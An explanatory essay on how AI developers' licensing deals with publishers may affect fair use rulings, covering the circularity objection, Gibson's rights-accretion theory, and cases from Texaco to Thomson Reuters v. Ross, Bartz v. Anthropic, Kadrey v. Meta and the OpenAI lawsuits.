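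Each developer could be right about this and all of them could still end up worse off. Suppose ten developers each face $5 billion of other claims, and each new licence raises every developer's chance of losing by 0.05 percentage points. Signing a licence then adds $2.5 million to the developer's own expected losses in its other cases. If the licence is priced at $30 million and still saves the developer $10 million compared with going to court, the developer signs. But the licence also adds $2.5 million to the expected losses of each of the other nine developers, or $22.5 million in total, which the developer that signs has no reason to consider.

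If ten developers sign ten deals each, each saves $100 million on the lawsuits it avoids. But the hundred deals together raise every developer's chance of losing the other claims by five percentage points, which costs each one $250 million. Each is therefore $150 million worse off than if none had signed. Even so, no developer gains by stopping on its own, because giving up its ten deals would avoid only $25 million of harm and lose the $100 million in savings.

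Gibson described this collective action problem among users of copyrighted work long before AI companies began to sign licences. He noted that a user who refuses to pay while everyone else pays has a weaker fair use argument. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled against a copy shop that had refused to pay publishers for the course materials it copied for students. Its competitors had been paying, which helped the publishers show that a licensing market existed.

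Gibson originally thought that users would find it very hard to cooperate, but he later admitted that documentary film-makers had proved him wrong. In 2005 they published a joint statement of what they considered fair use, and they persuaded insurers and others in the industry to accept it. AI developers would find this harder because they have no comparable agreement about which training is fair, and competitors who jointly refused to buy licences could face an antitrust suit. A developer could insist on a clause saying that it doesn't believe it needs the licence. Gibson says such clauses have had some success in patent cases, but they wouldn't hide the payment.

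The effect of each licence probably shrinks as the number of licences grows. The first ten might persuade a judge that a market exists, but ten more would add little once there are a few hundred. The belief that one more licence hardly matters is therefore a good explanation for a deal in 2026, but it doesn't explain OpenAI's July 2023 deal with the Associated Press well, because very few other licences existed then.

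Developers may also have doubted that licences would matter to courts at all. The judge in Meta's case did later reject the authors' argument about lost licence fees, but nobody could have been sure of that outcome in 2023.

OpenAI's early deals remain the hardest to explain, because it was one of the developers with the most to lose from evidence of a licensing market, yet it became the most frequent buyer. Meta estimated internally that OpenAI was spending well over $230 million a year on licensed data. Access to good data may be enough to explain the spending. Lemley and Noti-Victor suggest that large developers may also benefit because their competitors have to pay. They accept, however, that wanting to resolve legal uncertainty is a legitimate motive and that intent is hard to prove.

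### Who can afford certainty

Two developers with the same chance of losing the same lawsuit may still make different decisions, because one can raise money more cheaply than the other. If the original $100 million claim had no effect on other cases and took four years to resolve, with all the costs falling at the end, a large company that can raise money at 8% a year would pay up to about $29 million today to avoid an expected cost of $40 million. A start-up whose investors expect a return of 30% a year would pay only about $14 million. If the publisher also discounts future money at 8%, it will want at least $14.7 million, so it can make a deal with the large company but not with the start-up.

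A developer's decision to pay also depends on how much cash it has. Lemley and Noti-Victor point out that established developers are now large and profitable enough to pay for past copying if a settlement requires it, and could keep running their existing models meanwhile. A small company might have to choose between buying a licence and paying for the computers to train a model.

The number of claims a company faces also affects how much certainty it can buy. The developer of a music generator might cover much of its risk through deals with a few record companies. Suno and Udio, two AI music start-ups, both settled with Warner Music in November 2025 and signed licensing deals with it. A general-purpose language model trains on the work of millions of people, and no realistic number of individual licences could cover them all. A class settlement such as Anthropic's can resolve many claims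 at once, but usually only after somebody has sued.

A start-up with little money and no insurance faces a different decision. Suppose its assets total $15 million. Defending the $100 million lawsuit would cost it $10 million, leaving $5 million that it has a 30% chance of losing. Its expected cost is $11.5 million, well below the publisher's original minimum price of $20 million. The publisher would accept less, though, because it could never collect a $100 million award. Suing would cost it $10 million for a 30% chance of getting $5 million. Unless the publisher wants an injunction or a precedent, it has no reason to sue, so the start-up has no reason to buy a licence.

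Insurance could make such a company more likely to pay. In the film industry, insurers typically issue a policy only after film-makers get permission for the material they use. A start-up without insurance faces no such requirement, but it has no insurer to help with its legal costs if a rights holder sues.

A start-up becomes worth suing once it has raised a lot of money or become valuable enough for someone to buy, because a rights holder then has something to collect. It may therefore make sense for a start-up to train without permission at first and buy licences later. Suno's history fits that pattern. Jurcys and Fenwick quote one of its investors, who said he probably wouldn't have invested if the company had started with record label deals. "I think they needed to make this product without constraints," he said.

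## Whether licences can turn a fair use into an unfair one

Whatever a developer's reasons for buying a licence, a court may count it against other developers. The argument for doing so is that unlicensed copying causes lost-licensing harm, and it has four steps:

1. A market exists for licences that permit the disputed use, or one is likely to develop.
2. The fourth fair use factor protects that market, as well as the market for the work itself.
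3. Copying without a licence deprives the owner of a fee in that market.
4. The copying therefore causes harm that counts against fair use.

Suppose publishers sell permission to train on a book for $5,000, and a developer trains on 1,000 of their books without paying. On this argument, the publishers have lost $5 million, even if readers buy just as many copies as before.

The circularity objection is that publishers have lost nothing unless the developer owed them a licence fee. If training is fair use, it needs no licence, and the publishers had no right to charge for one. Restaurants could start selling critics permission to review their food, and nervous critics might pay, but a critic who published a review without paying would not have taken anything from the restaurant.

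The objection is to the claim that the fourth factor protects this market. The factor can only protect income that the owner has a right to, and the court is weighing the factors to find out whether the owner has that right. The objection applies even if people buy licences and the publishers would be richer if the developer had bought some.

### From Texaco to Google Books

Judges have known about the problem for decades. The oil company Texaco subscribed to scientific journals, and its researchers photocopied articles that interested them. Eighty-three publishers sued, complaining that the company's four to five hundred researchers did this repeatedly, according to the Copyright Office's case summary, *Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc*. The ruling concerned one researcher, who had copied eight articles for personal research and reference.

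In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc* (1994), the federal appeals court in New York (the Second Circuit) counted the publishers' lost licence fees against Texaco's claim of fair use, and Texaco lost. Texaco could have bought permission to photocopy the journals from the Copyright Clearance Center, a non-profit body with which the publishers had registered them. The court acknowledged that participation in the Center's scheme was limited but considered it a workable market.

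The court also recognised that this reasoning could be circular. An owner can always claim to have lost a fee for the disputed use, so counting every lost fee would decide the fourth factor for the owner in every case. The court therefore counted only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed".

That test excludes far-fetched markets but is still partly circular. In dissent, Judge Jacobs pointed out that a photocopying market would develop only if courts rejected Texaco's defence, yet the court needed that market to reject it. Gibson agrees with the dissent. The criticism is most persuasive against the words "likely to be developed", because the court's own ruling largely determines whether people will start to pay. It is weaker against an already active market, though even there the licences may show only that buyers feared a lawsuit.

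In February 1996, three judges of another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, accepted the circularity objection and sided with the copy shop that had refused to pay publishers for course materials. They disregarded the lost permission fees because the publishers' right to those fees was the question in dispute. The full court then reheard the case and ruled for the publishers. Judge Merritt dissented, arguing that if the publishers had no right to many of the fees they were collecting, courts should not treat that income as a reason to let them collect more.

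The Second Circuit set a firmer limit in a case about the Grateful Dead. In 2003 Dorling Kindersley published a 480-page history of the band with more than 2,000 images. Seven of them showed concert posters and tickets whose copyright Bill Graham Archives claimed to own. Dorling Kindersley had asked for permission, but when the two sides couldn't agree on a fee, it printed the images anyway, each at less than a twentieth of its original size.

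In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley Limited* (2006), the archive argued that it had an established business in licensing its images for books, and that it had lost Dorling Kindersley's fee and the chance to collect fees from others. The Second Circuit accepted that courts may consider lost licensing revenue, as *Texaco* had established. But it found the use transformative, because Dorling Kindersley's book presented the posters as records of historical events rather than as art or advertising. It held, as Gibson recounts, that an owner can't prevent a transformative use by selling licences for it, even if some users are willing to buy them.

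This rule partly removes the circularity. A court can decide whether a use is transformative by comparing its purpose with that of the original, without asking whether anyone pays for that use. Dorling Kindersley also did not hurt its case by asking for a licence first.

The Google Books ruling of 2015 applied similar reasoning to mass copying. The authors claimed that Google had deprived them of a market for licensing search tools and snippets. The Second Circuit held that copyright gave them no exclusive right to supply the kind of information about their books that Google's search tool supplied. Existing licences for digital books didn't help the authors, because those licences gave readers access to much more of the text. Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the opinion, had also ruled against Texaco as the trial judge in 1992, and he evidently saw no conflict between the two results. Google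 copied books to help people find them, whereas Texaco's researchers copied articles to read them, which is the ordinary use of a journal.

Under these rulings, licences are most likely to change the result when the other factors leave a judge undecided. A use as transformative as Google's should be safe however many licences owners sell, while someone who copies whole works for their ordinary purpose will probably lose even if the licensing market is small.

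### Gibson's account of rights accretion

Gibson's theory, which he published in 2007 and called rights accretion, explains how licences could gradually shrink fair use without any change in the statute. He illustrates it with an example that runs over several years:

1. In the first year, someone wants to use part of a copyrighted work. Nobody sells licences for that kind of use, and the user has an 80% chance of winning on fair use. Because losing would be so expensive, the user finds an owner willing to sell a licence and buys one anyway.
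2. Other people in the same position do likewise, and by the third year there is an active market.
3. In the fourth year, the chance of winning has fallen to 20%, because a judge would now see that people normally pay.
4. A related use that once seemed completely safe now has only an 80% chance of winning. Cautious users start to buy licences for that use too, and the process begins again.

Gibson invented the percentages to illustrate the process, which can happen without anyone planning it. But he notes that owners could speed it up by selling cheap licences until a market exists, then raising the price once a fair use defence is no longer plausible. He suspects, but hasn't investigated, that this strategy may be making academic libraries pay more for digital material.

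People who refuse to buy licences do little to slow the process. They tend to keep quiet about relying on fair use, while owners have an incentive to publicise the licences they sell. A judge who looks at industry practice will therefore overestimate how common it is to pay.

Evidence of rights accretion would have to show that users buy licences for uses that were probably fair already, that judges cite those licences when they rule against later users, and that the later users would have won if the licences had not existed.

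Gibson presents plenty of evidence of unnecessary licensing, in film and other industries. Some publishers make their authors get permission for any quotation over a fixed length, sometimes as short as 100 words. The New York Times sought a licence to quote four lines of poetry in a column that made fun of publishers. The makers of the documentary *Mad Hot Ballroom* cut a moment when someone shouted three words from a pop song, because the song's owner wanted $5,000.

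Gibson's evidence that courts then rely on such licences comes mainly from Texaco and the copy-shop case. The copy-shop case fits his theory better, because the court counted other shops' payments against the shop that refused to pay. But that shop was selling word-for-word copies and might have lost anyway. Gibson doesn't compare similar disputes from before and after a licensing market appeared, a comparison that could isolate the effect of the licences.

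There is some evidence that the demand for licences spread after Texaco. Gibson says the ruling gave the Copyright Clearance Center a huge boost, and by 1999 it was trying to sell photocopying licences to federal agencies. In a Justice Department opinion, *Whether Government Reproduction of Copyrighted Materials Invariably is a "Fair Use"*, Moss (1999) advised agencies that bought a licence to try to exclude from it any photocopying they believed in good faith to be lawful. An agency that followed this advice would avoid creating evidence that fair copying needs a licence.

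But fair use has not steadily shrunk since 2007. Gibson himself credits the Google Books litigation with enlarging it. Scholars including Sag and Pamela Samuelson have argued that fair use is more predictable than he assumed, which would give cautious users less reason to buy licences they don't need.

Gibson isn't convinced, because in Sag's study a defendant had an 87% chance of winning only if the use was transformative, the copying was partial and the defendant was an individual. An AI developer is usually a company that copies whole works, so it meets at most the first of those conditions.

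AI training also differs from the industries Gibson had in mind. He expected rights accretion to be strongest where copying is easy to notice and where investors, insurers and distributors all have to approve a project. He thought it would be weaker in software, where companies rarely reveal their source code. Training is similar to software because a model's answers seldom reveal which books it trained on. But the largest developers can easily afford licences, and lawsuits have since revealed some of what they copied. The pressure to buy unnecessary licences may therefore have been weak in AI until the lawsuits began.

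### Why courts might count new markets anyway

Some economists would say that fair use should shrink as licensing becomes easier. In 1982 the legal scholar Wendy Gordon argued that fair use allows worthwhile uses to go ahead when finding the owner and negotiating a price would be too difficult. If users regularly manage to buy licences, that justification disappears. On this view, the Texaco court applied fair use correctly, because Texaco no longer had a good reason not to pay once the Copyright Clearance Center had made it practical.

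Gibson replies that a licence bought out of fear gives a court little evidence of whether society benefits from requiring one. It may be rational for a film-maker to pay $5,000 for three words even if the public is no better off when film-makers have to pay.

Gordon later argued that some uses are fair for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to buy a licence. In 1984, for example, the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programmes at home and watch them later. Netflix and other streaming services have since made it much easier to pay for the same convenience. The ruling may be out of date if it was based on the difficulty of paying, but it probably still holds if it was based on what people may do in the privacy of their own homes.

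The fourth factor also refers to the "potential market" for a work, so Congress evidently didn't want courts to ignore a market just because it was new or hadn't formed yet.

Ignoring new markets would also reward whoever copied first. A developer could train on millions of works before their owners could sell licences, then cite the lack of licences as proof that no market existed. The defence would grow stronger as more developers did this. The near absence of training licences when the first AI lawsuits began in 2022 is weak evidence that a market could not develop, because developers who expected to win on fair use had little reason to buy them.

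Circular reasoning can therefore favour either side. If people buy licences because they fear losing in court, or go without them because they expect to win, their choice is poor evidence of whether the law requires payment.

A court could partly avoid both problems by asking whether licensing would be practical if the law required it. That depends on whether the owner and the user could find each other and agree on a price, and whether doing so would cost less than the use is worth. The answer wouldn't show that the owner has a right to be paid, but it would depend less on what people currently believe about the law.

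### The Copyright Office's conditions

The U.S. Copyright Office came close to this approach in its May 2025 report. It concluded that lost licence fees can count as harm under the fourth factor, and that a market need not be long-established or cover every work. If licences are available to meet developers' needs, the Office said, the fourth factor will count against developers who train without one. But if the obstacles to licensing a type of work cannot be overcome, there is no working market to harm, and the factor may favour fair use.

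The answer therefore depends on the type of work. The Office thought licensing was most promising where one company controls a large collection of high-quality material, such as a stock photography agency, a national news outlet, a record company or a film studio. It cited reports that Shutterstock had earned $104 million from AI licensing in a year and that the academic publisher Wiley expected to make $44 million from its AI deals.

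The Office was much less sure about social media posts, personal blogs, product reviews and other work that people post online without expecting payment. Finding and paying everyone who wrote them could cost more than the works are worth for training. The Office cited earlier cases in which courts found no market for similar reasons. One judge thought licences for lawyers' written work would be too expensive to arrange, and an appeals court agreed there was no market for a post in an online comment thread.

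On this approach, a developer that trained one model on newspapers, pop songs and forum posts might have a good defence for the forum posts but a weaker one for the newspapers and songs. The defence for the forum posts would also weaken if someone later set up an easy way to license them.

The Office heard objections from both sides before publishing its report. Anthropic warned that a rule always requiring licences would make most works unavailable to developers, because nobody actively manages or licenses them. The computer scientist Katherine Lee and colleagues made the circularity objection. Music publishers replied that developers were already buying training licences, and Universal Music expected no legal or practical barriers to selling more. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argued that developers can't justify unlicensed copying just because they would rather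 not pay. In the report, the Office accepted that a market exists for some works but doubted that one will emerge for all of them.

The Office answered the circularity objection briefly, quoting the Texaco court's warning about counting every missing fee and adopting the same test for which markets count. It did not mention the Bill Graham ruling in its discussion of lost licensing, although it said elsewhere that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative. If such training is transformative enough for the Bill Graham rule to apply, the sale of training licences shouldn't count against it. The Office might reply that some uses are only slightly transformative, and that copying millions of whole works is very different from printing seven small pictures in a book. But it did not explain how transformative a use must be before lost licence fees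 no longer count against it.

The report does not bind the courts. The Office released it as a "pre-publication" version on 9 May 2025, and Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training* (2025) noted that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, was dismissed less than 24 hours later. The Office had promised to publish a final version soon and expected no substantive changes, but HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak* (2025) reported that it had not yet done so that July.

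### When the buyers only wanted access

Suppose ten developers each pay a newspaper $20 million a year for a live feed of its articles and access to its paywalled archive. Each contract also permits training, as some real deals do, but each developer would have paid $19 million for access alone. The newspaper then sues a start-up that trained on articles it found on the open web. The newspaper presents the ten contracts, together worth $200 million a year, as evidence of what it has lost.

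Under the contracts, the developers paid $190 million for access, which the newspaper could sell even if copyright didn't exist. Companies also pay for feeds of share prices and football scores, though nobody can own the copyright in a fact. The contracts are therefore weaker evidence of a thriving market for training licences than they seem. To separate payment for access from payment for permission, a court could ask what the developers would have paid if every article had been out of copyright. Here they would have paid $19 million each, which leaves $1 million each for permission.

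The Texaco case didn't raise this difficulty. Texaco already had access to the journals because it subscribed to them, so a licence from the Copyright Clearance Center offered it only permission to copy.

Patent law offers a better guide. Courts sometimes treat licences as evidence that an invention deserved its patent, on the theory that nobody would pay to use an obvious idea. But they discount a licence if the fee was suspiciously low or if the buyer also got something else of value. In 1924 the Supreme Court gave little weight to a licence in a dispute over tyre-making machinery. The fee was less than 1% of the cost of a machine, and the Court thought a small manufacturer would be wise to pay it just to avoid trouble. Gibson wants fair use courts also to ask why people bought licences, as well as whether they did. A court that took his advice would give the newspaper's ten contracts little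 weight.

The newspaper could reasonably reply that the Texaco test also covers markets that are likely to develop. Its contracts show that it and the developers can agree on terms, including a clause about training. If the law required developers to pay for permission to train, the two sides could presumably agree on a price. The contracts are weak evidence that a market for training permission already exists, but better evidence that one would be practical.

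Even the $1 million is hard to interpret, because the price depended on what the developers believed about the law. They would have paid nothing for permission if they had all been certain that training was fair use, and might have paid much more than $1 million if they had been certain that it was infringement. A court that used the price to help decide whether training is fair would be relying partly on the developers' guesses about how courts would rule.

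The start-up's best defence would be that its training was as transformative as Google's search tool, in which case the contracts shouldn't matter. If the court considered the training only modestly transformative, the contracts might decide the case, and the start-up would have to show that its competitors were mostly paying for access. The best evidence would be in the records of their negotiations with the newspaper, which neither the competitors nor the newspaper is likely to hand over without a court order.

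## How courts have treated licensing markets in AI cases

American judges have considered lost licence fees in only a few AI cases, and in none did a developer clearly lose because other developers had bought licences. The closest is the case against Ross Intelligence, a legal-search start-up whose fair use defence failed on appeal in September 2026. But Ross had copied from a direct competitor that had refused to sell it a licence.

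### The licence Ross couldn't buy

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering a competition to solve a problem using IBM's Watson computer. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask a question in plain English and get back the passages from court rulings that answered it. Ross's system searched about ten million judicial opinions, which nobody owns, and returned passages word for word rather than generating text.

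Ross needed examples of good answers to train its system, and Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, had millions. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a ruling, and link each one to the passage it summarises. Ross asked for a licence to train on Westlaw's content. According to the ABA Journal, Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

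Ross then bought training data from LegalEase Solutions. According to the Third Circuit, LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passages were most often those that Westlaw's editors had linked to those headnotes. Ross's system therefore learned partly from the editors' matching of legal points to passages, although its users never saw a headnote.

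Thomson Reuters and Ross disagreed about how much of LegalEase's work on the memos was copied. The District of Delaware's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023) records that LegalEase wrote some memos by hand and produced others with the help of a text-scraping bot. Thomson Reuters said the questions were essentially headnotes with question marks on the end, and that all 25,000 memos were copies. Ross said lawyers had drafted the questions and the headnotes had only influenced them.

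Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the underlying opinions. The trial judge compared the texts and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of the headnotes had been copied. The fair use rulings concern those 2,243 headnotes.

### Two rulings by the same judge

Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge temporarily sitting as a trial judge, ruled on Ross's defence twice. In September 2023 he left it to a jury. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he was unsure whether Thomson Reuters intended to license its headnotes for AI training and whether Ross competed with Westlaw.

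Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, revised his earlier ruling on 11 February 2025, before any jury had heard the case, and rejected Ross's fair use defence. He decided the second and third factors for Ross because headnotes are not very creative and Ross did not show them to the public. But he gave more weight to the first and fourth factors, which he decided for Thomson Reuters.

Bibas found that Ross had harmed the market for Westlaw, by building a substitute for it, and a potential market for data to train legal AI tools. He didn't think it mattered whether Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own tools, writing that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2025).

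The ruling clearly endorsed lost licensing as a form of harm, and it did not depend on any actual deal. Ross had the burden of proof, and Judge Bibas held that it had not shown that these markets didn't exist or wouldn't be harmed.

Which side bears the burden of proof could matter a great deal to later defendants. Ross had to prove that a potential market for headnotes as training data didn't exist, and it failed even without evidence of a busy trade in them. A start-up with the same burden in 2026 would also have to overcome evidence of hundreds of licensing deals, at least if the judge accepted that licences for news or books are relevant to its own kind of data.

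Even so, the training-data market probably didn't change the result in 2025. Without it, Ross would still have copied a competitor's work to build a rival product, and the two factors Bibas considered most important would still have gone against Ross.

The growth of licensing between the two rulings doesn't seem to explain Bibas's change of mind either, although OpenAI signed with Axel Springer, the Financial Times and News Corp in that period. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, he had come to think that the parties' real dispute was over how the law applied to the facts, which he could decide without a jury.

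Bibas's finding that Ross's use was not transformative mattered more. If he had found it highly transformative, he could have followed the Second Circuit's Grateful Dead ruling and disregarded the lost fees. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) thought this finding needed more explanation and pointed out that courts had previously allowed companies to copy whole works as an intermediate step, including for Google's book search. Bibas came closest to distinguishing those cases when he observed that Ross, like Westlaw, helped people find relevant judicial opinions.

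Copyright law generally lets owners stay out of a market, so Thomson Reuters could complain of losing a licence fee even after refusing to sell Ross a licence. In 1998 the Second Circuit ruled against the publisher of a *Seinfeld* trivia book, although the show's producers had shown little interest in publishing one. But Ross could not have bought a licence, so its case is a poor guide to how courts will treat a developer that could have bought one and decided not to.

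### What the appeals court relied on

Bibas let Ross appeal before the rest of the case was over. According to *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), he acknowledged that existing precedent made both main issues hard: whether headnotes are original enough for copyright, and whether Ross's use was fair.

In its appeal brief, *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025), Thomson Reuters claimed three separate kinds of market harm. Ross's product could replace Westlaw, and Ross's copying could both make the headnotes less valuable as material for Thomson Reuters' own AI tools and damage a potential market for training licences. Sterne Kessler reports that, as evidence of this licensing market, Thomson Reuters pointed out that Ross had paid another company after failing to get a licence.

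The payment to LegalEase is weak evidence of a licensing market because it covered the labour of writing and grading 25,000 memos, so it doesn't show what Ross would have paid for permission to copy headnotes. Ross's original request to Thomson Reuters is better evidence, since it shows that at least one developer wanted a licence.

Ross replied that nobody sells individual headnotes and that it was the only company to have used them for AI. But Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus, on the headnotes, so the second claim was true, at best, only of outside developers.

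The Third Circuit judges seemed more interested in competition. Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the June 2026 argument between Thomson Reuters and Ross asking whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative. According to Sterne Kessler, the judges also questioned whether the burden of proof should drive the analysis of market harm. If courts stopped relying on that burden, rights holders might have to produce more evidence of a licensing market than Thomson Reuters did.

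On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the panel, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote in her introduction that the use was unfair because Ross aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross had run advertisements comparing the two services, charged similar prices and won over some law firms that had used Westlaw.

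Published accounts disagree about whether the panel also relied on lost licences. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, writes that the panel ruled against fair use wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. Such a rule would make almost any licensing deal legally important.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a more detailed account, attributes the market harm to Ross's attempt to build a substitute in Westlaw's own market. This reading is more convincing because it matches the judges' questions at the hearing and the panel's summary of its reasons, which doesn't mention licences. The panel may have treated lost licences as a further harm, but competition with Westlaw seems to have been enough.

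The panel's reasoning on the first factor supports the same conclusion, because it found the use "minimally transformative, at best". Montgomery-Reeves accepted that training an AI system was arguably a slightly different use of the headnotes. But TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that she considered it only an intermediate step towards a competing research service. Google's book search was different because people don't use it instead of reading the books, and it could lead them to buy copies.

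Ross also argued that it had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. According to Brinsa, the panel answered that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross hadn't needed any of them, because it could have written its questions from the free opinions. The panel held that Ross couldn't justify copying the headnotes just because they were easier to use.

The ruling's reach beyond legal search is uncertain. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the panel emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expected plaintiffs to test its reasoning against generative models almost immediately. Before the argument, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) had listed other differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: headnotes are less creative than most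 of the works in those cases, and Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner.

Advocates on both sides nevertheless treated the ruling as important. The Copyright Alliance published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the Authors Alliance, which favours broad access to knowledge, complained of a disservice to fair use.

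The reasoning in Ross applies most naturally to AI products that do the same job as the works they copy. A chatbot that retrieves this morning's articles to report the news resembles Ross more than a general-purpose model trained on the same articles years ago does. A novelist would find the ruling harder to use against a general-purpose model, because most people don't use one in place of a particular novel.

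### Why licences didn't help the authors

The authors who sued Anthropic and Meta had more evidence of a licensing market than Thomson Reuters, but their judges gave it no weight.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on their books. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use and highly transformative. He also allowed Anthropic to scan the books it had bought, but not to keep a permanent library of pirated copies. The case then settled, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning.

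The authors suing Anthropic argued that unlicensed training displaced an emerging market for licences. Anthropic's conduct gave this argument some support. It had hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain books. He contacted major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. Judge Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had persisted, because another large technology company soon reached one with a major publisher. Anthropic objected that negotiating for the rights would cost more than the rights were worth.

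Alsup assumed without deciding that a market for licensing books for AI training could develop, but held that the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to exploit that market. On this reasoning, the plaintiffs would have lost the point even if every large developer had been licensing books for training.

Before excluding the licensing fees, Alsup had already found the training highly transformative by comparing its purpose with that of the books. That finding didn't depend on whether anyone was paying, so it gave him an independent reason to exclude the fees. Without that reason, his reasoning could look like the circularity objection in reverse, since it denies authors the fees because the use is fair.

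Under his ruling, developers still have to pay for a lawful copy of each book. If a developer bought a million books at $20 each, it would spend $20 million, plus the cost of scanning. Licences for the same books would cost $5 billion at the $5,000 a title that Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay HarperCollins. A rule that requires licences could therefore be far more expensive than one that requires only purchases, which would matter especially to small developers.

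Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which 13 authors had brought over its Llama models. The authors could point to other developers' licences and Meta's own attempts to buy books as evidence of a licensing market. The parties disputed whether such a market existed or was likely to develop, but Chhabria thought the answer made no difference.

Judge Chhabria openly relied on the circularity objection when he refused to count lost licensing fees for a transformative use, and he considered Meta's training highly transformative. He called the plaintiffs' claim to those fees and their complaint that Llama could repeat snippets of their books "clear losers". Even tests designed to extract text produced no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books.

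In both cases the judges first found that training was transformative and then disregarded the licensing market. Bibas found that Ross's use wasn't transformative and counted a market for which there was less evidence. The three judges disagreed on much, but their results fit a common rule that a licensing market counts only if the use is not transformative, or not transformative enough.

A few months earlier, another federal judge in California had declined to assume that a licensing right existed. Universal Music and other music publishers had asked for a preliminary injunction to stop Anthropic from training on their song lyrics while their case continued, arguing in part that Anthropic was damaging the market for training licences. Judge Eumi Lee refused the injunction in March 2025, observing that the publishers were asking her to define a licensing market before anyone had decided whether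 training was fair use. Her ruling didn't decide that question, and the publishers could still claim lost fees later.

### The split over market dilution

Alsup and Chhabria disagreed sharply about market dilution, the theory that AI output can harm works by flooding their market, even when it copies none of them. The authors suing Anthropic predicted an explosion of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing authors. In his view, copyright does not protect writers from that kind of competition.

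Chhabria thought the comparison missed the difference in scale. A child who learns to write may produce a few books, but one person with a language model can generate an enormous number with little effort. He believed this could make even highly transformative training unlawful in many cases.

The harm would vary by type of work. Chhabria doubted that AI-generated biographies would hurt sales of Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, which is famous enough for readers to seek out. But they might crowd out biographies by lesser-known writers. Typical romance and spy novels could be vulnerable for the same reason.

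The authors suing Meta lost anyway because they barely argued dilution and offered no meaningful evidence of it. Meta's expert found no sign that Llama had reduced sales of their books. Chhabria stressed that his ruling affected only these 13 authors and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful in general.

The main objection to market dilution is that copyright protects an author's expression, not the author's share of a market. If a novelist reads a hundred thrillers and writes a better one, the other thriller writers may lose sales, but none has a claim. Chhabria answered that the fourth factor concerns the effect of copying, and that a developer has to copy the books before its model can flood the market. The U.S. Copyright Office had also endorsed dilution in its May 2025 report, while acknowledging that this was uncharted territory.

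The market dilution theory would make licensing deals less important in fair use cases. If authors can defeat a fair use defence by showing that AI-generated books reduce their sales, they don't need to prove that anyone sells training licences. Developers would then have to pay even if none had ever signed a deal, and any deals would matter mainly as a guide to the price.

### The case against OpenAI

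The most important pending test is a set of more than a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI in the federal district court in New York. The plaintiffs include authors, the New York Times and other news organisations, and some are also suing Microsoft. Judge Sidney Stein is handling the cases together.

In October 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, meaning a decision without a trial. According to *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI infringed their copyright by copying works for training, some from pirated sources, and that its models' answers can infringe too. OpenAI argues that the training was fair use and that the answers don't infringe.

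The plaintiffs use OpenAI's own deals as evidence of a licensing market, in which OpenAI has been the most frequent buyer. The New York Times can also point to its contract with Amazon, and the author plaintiffs can point to Microsoft's deal with HarperCollins.

OpenAI has at least two plausible answers to the argument that its licensing deals show a market for training data. Most of its contracts pay for more than training, and it signed its first news deal, with the Associated Press, in July 2023, after releasing GPT-4. The deals are therefore better evidence that a market was likely to develop than that one existed when OpenAI copied the works for its early models.

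Stein must follow the Second Circuit's precedents, which don't all favour the same side. The Google Books and Grateful Dead rulings help OpenAI if its training is highly transformative, but a 2018 ruling against TVEyes, a media-monitoring company, is more helpful to the plaintiffs. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts around the clock and let business customers search for and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The Second Circuit found this somewhat transformative but still ruled for Fox News, because TVEyes had deprived Fox of licensing revenue.

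In Fox News v. TVEyes, TVEyes's customers were paying for searchable clips, which showed that the service had commercial value and that Fox might have earned money from it. The court therefore didn't need to rely on licences that other companies had bought out of fear of a lawsuit. The New York Times could similarly argue that ChatGPT's subscribers are paying partly for the newspaper's journalism.

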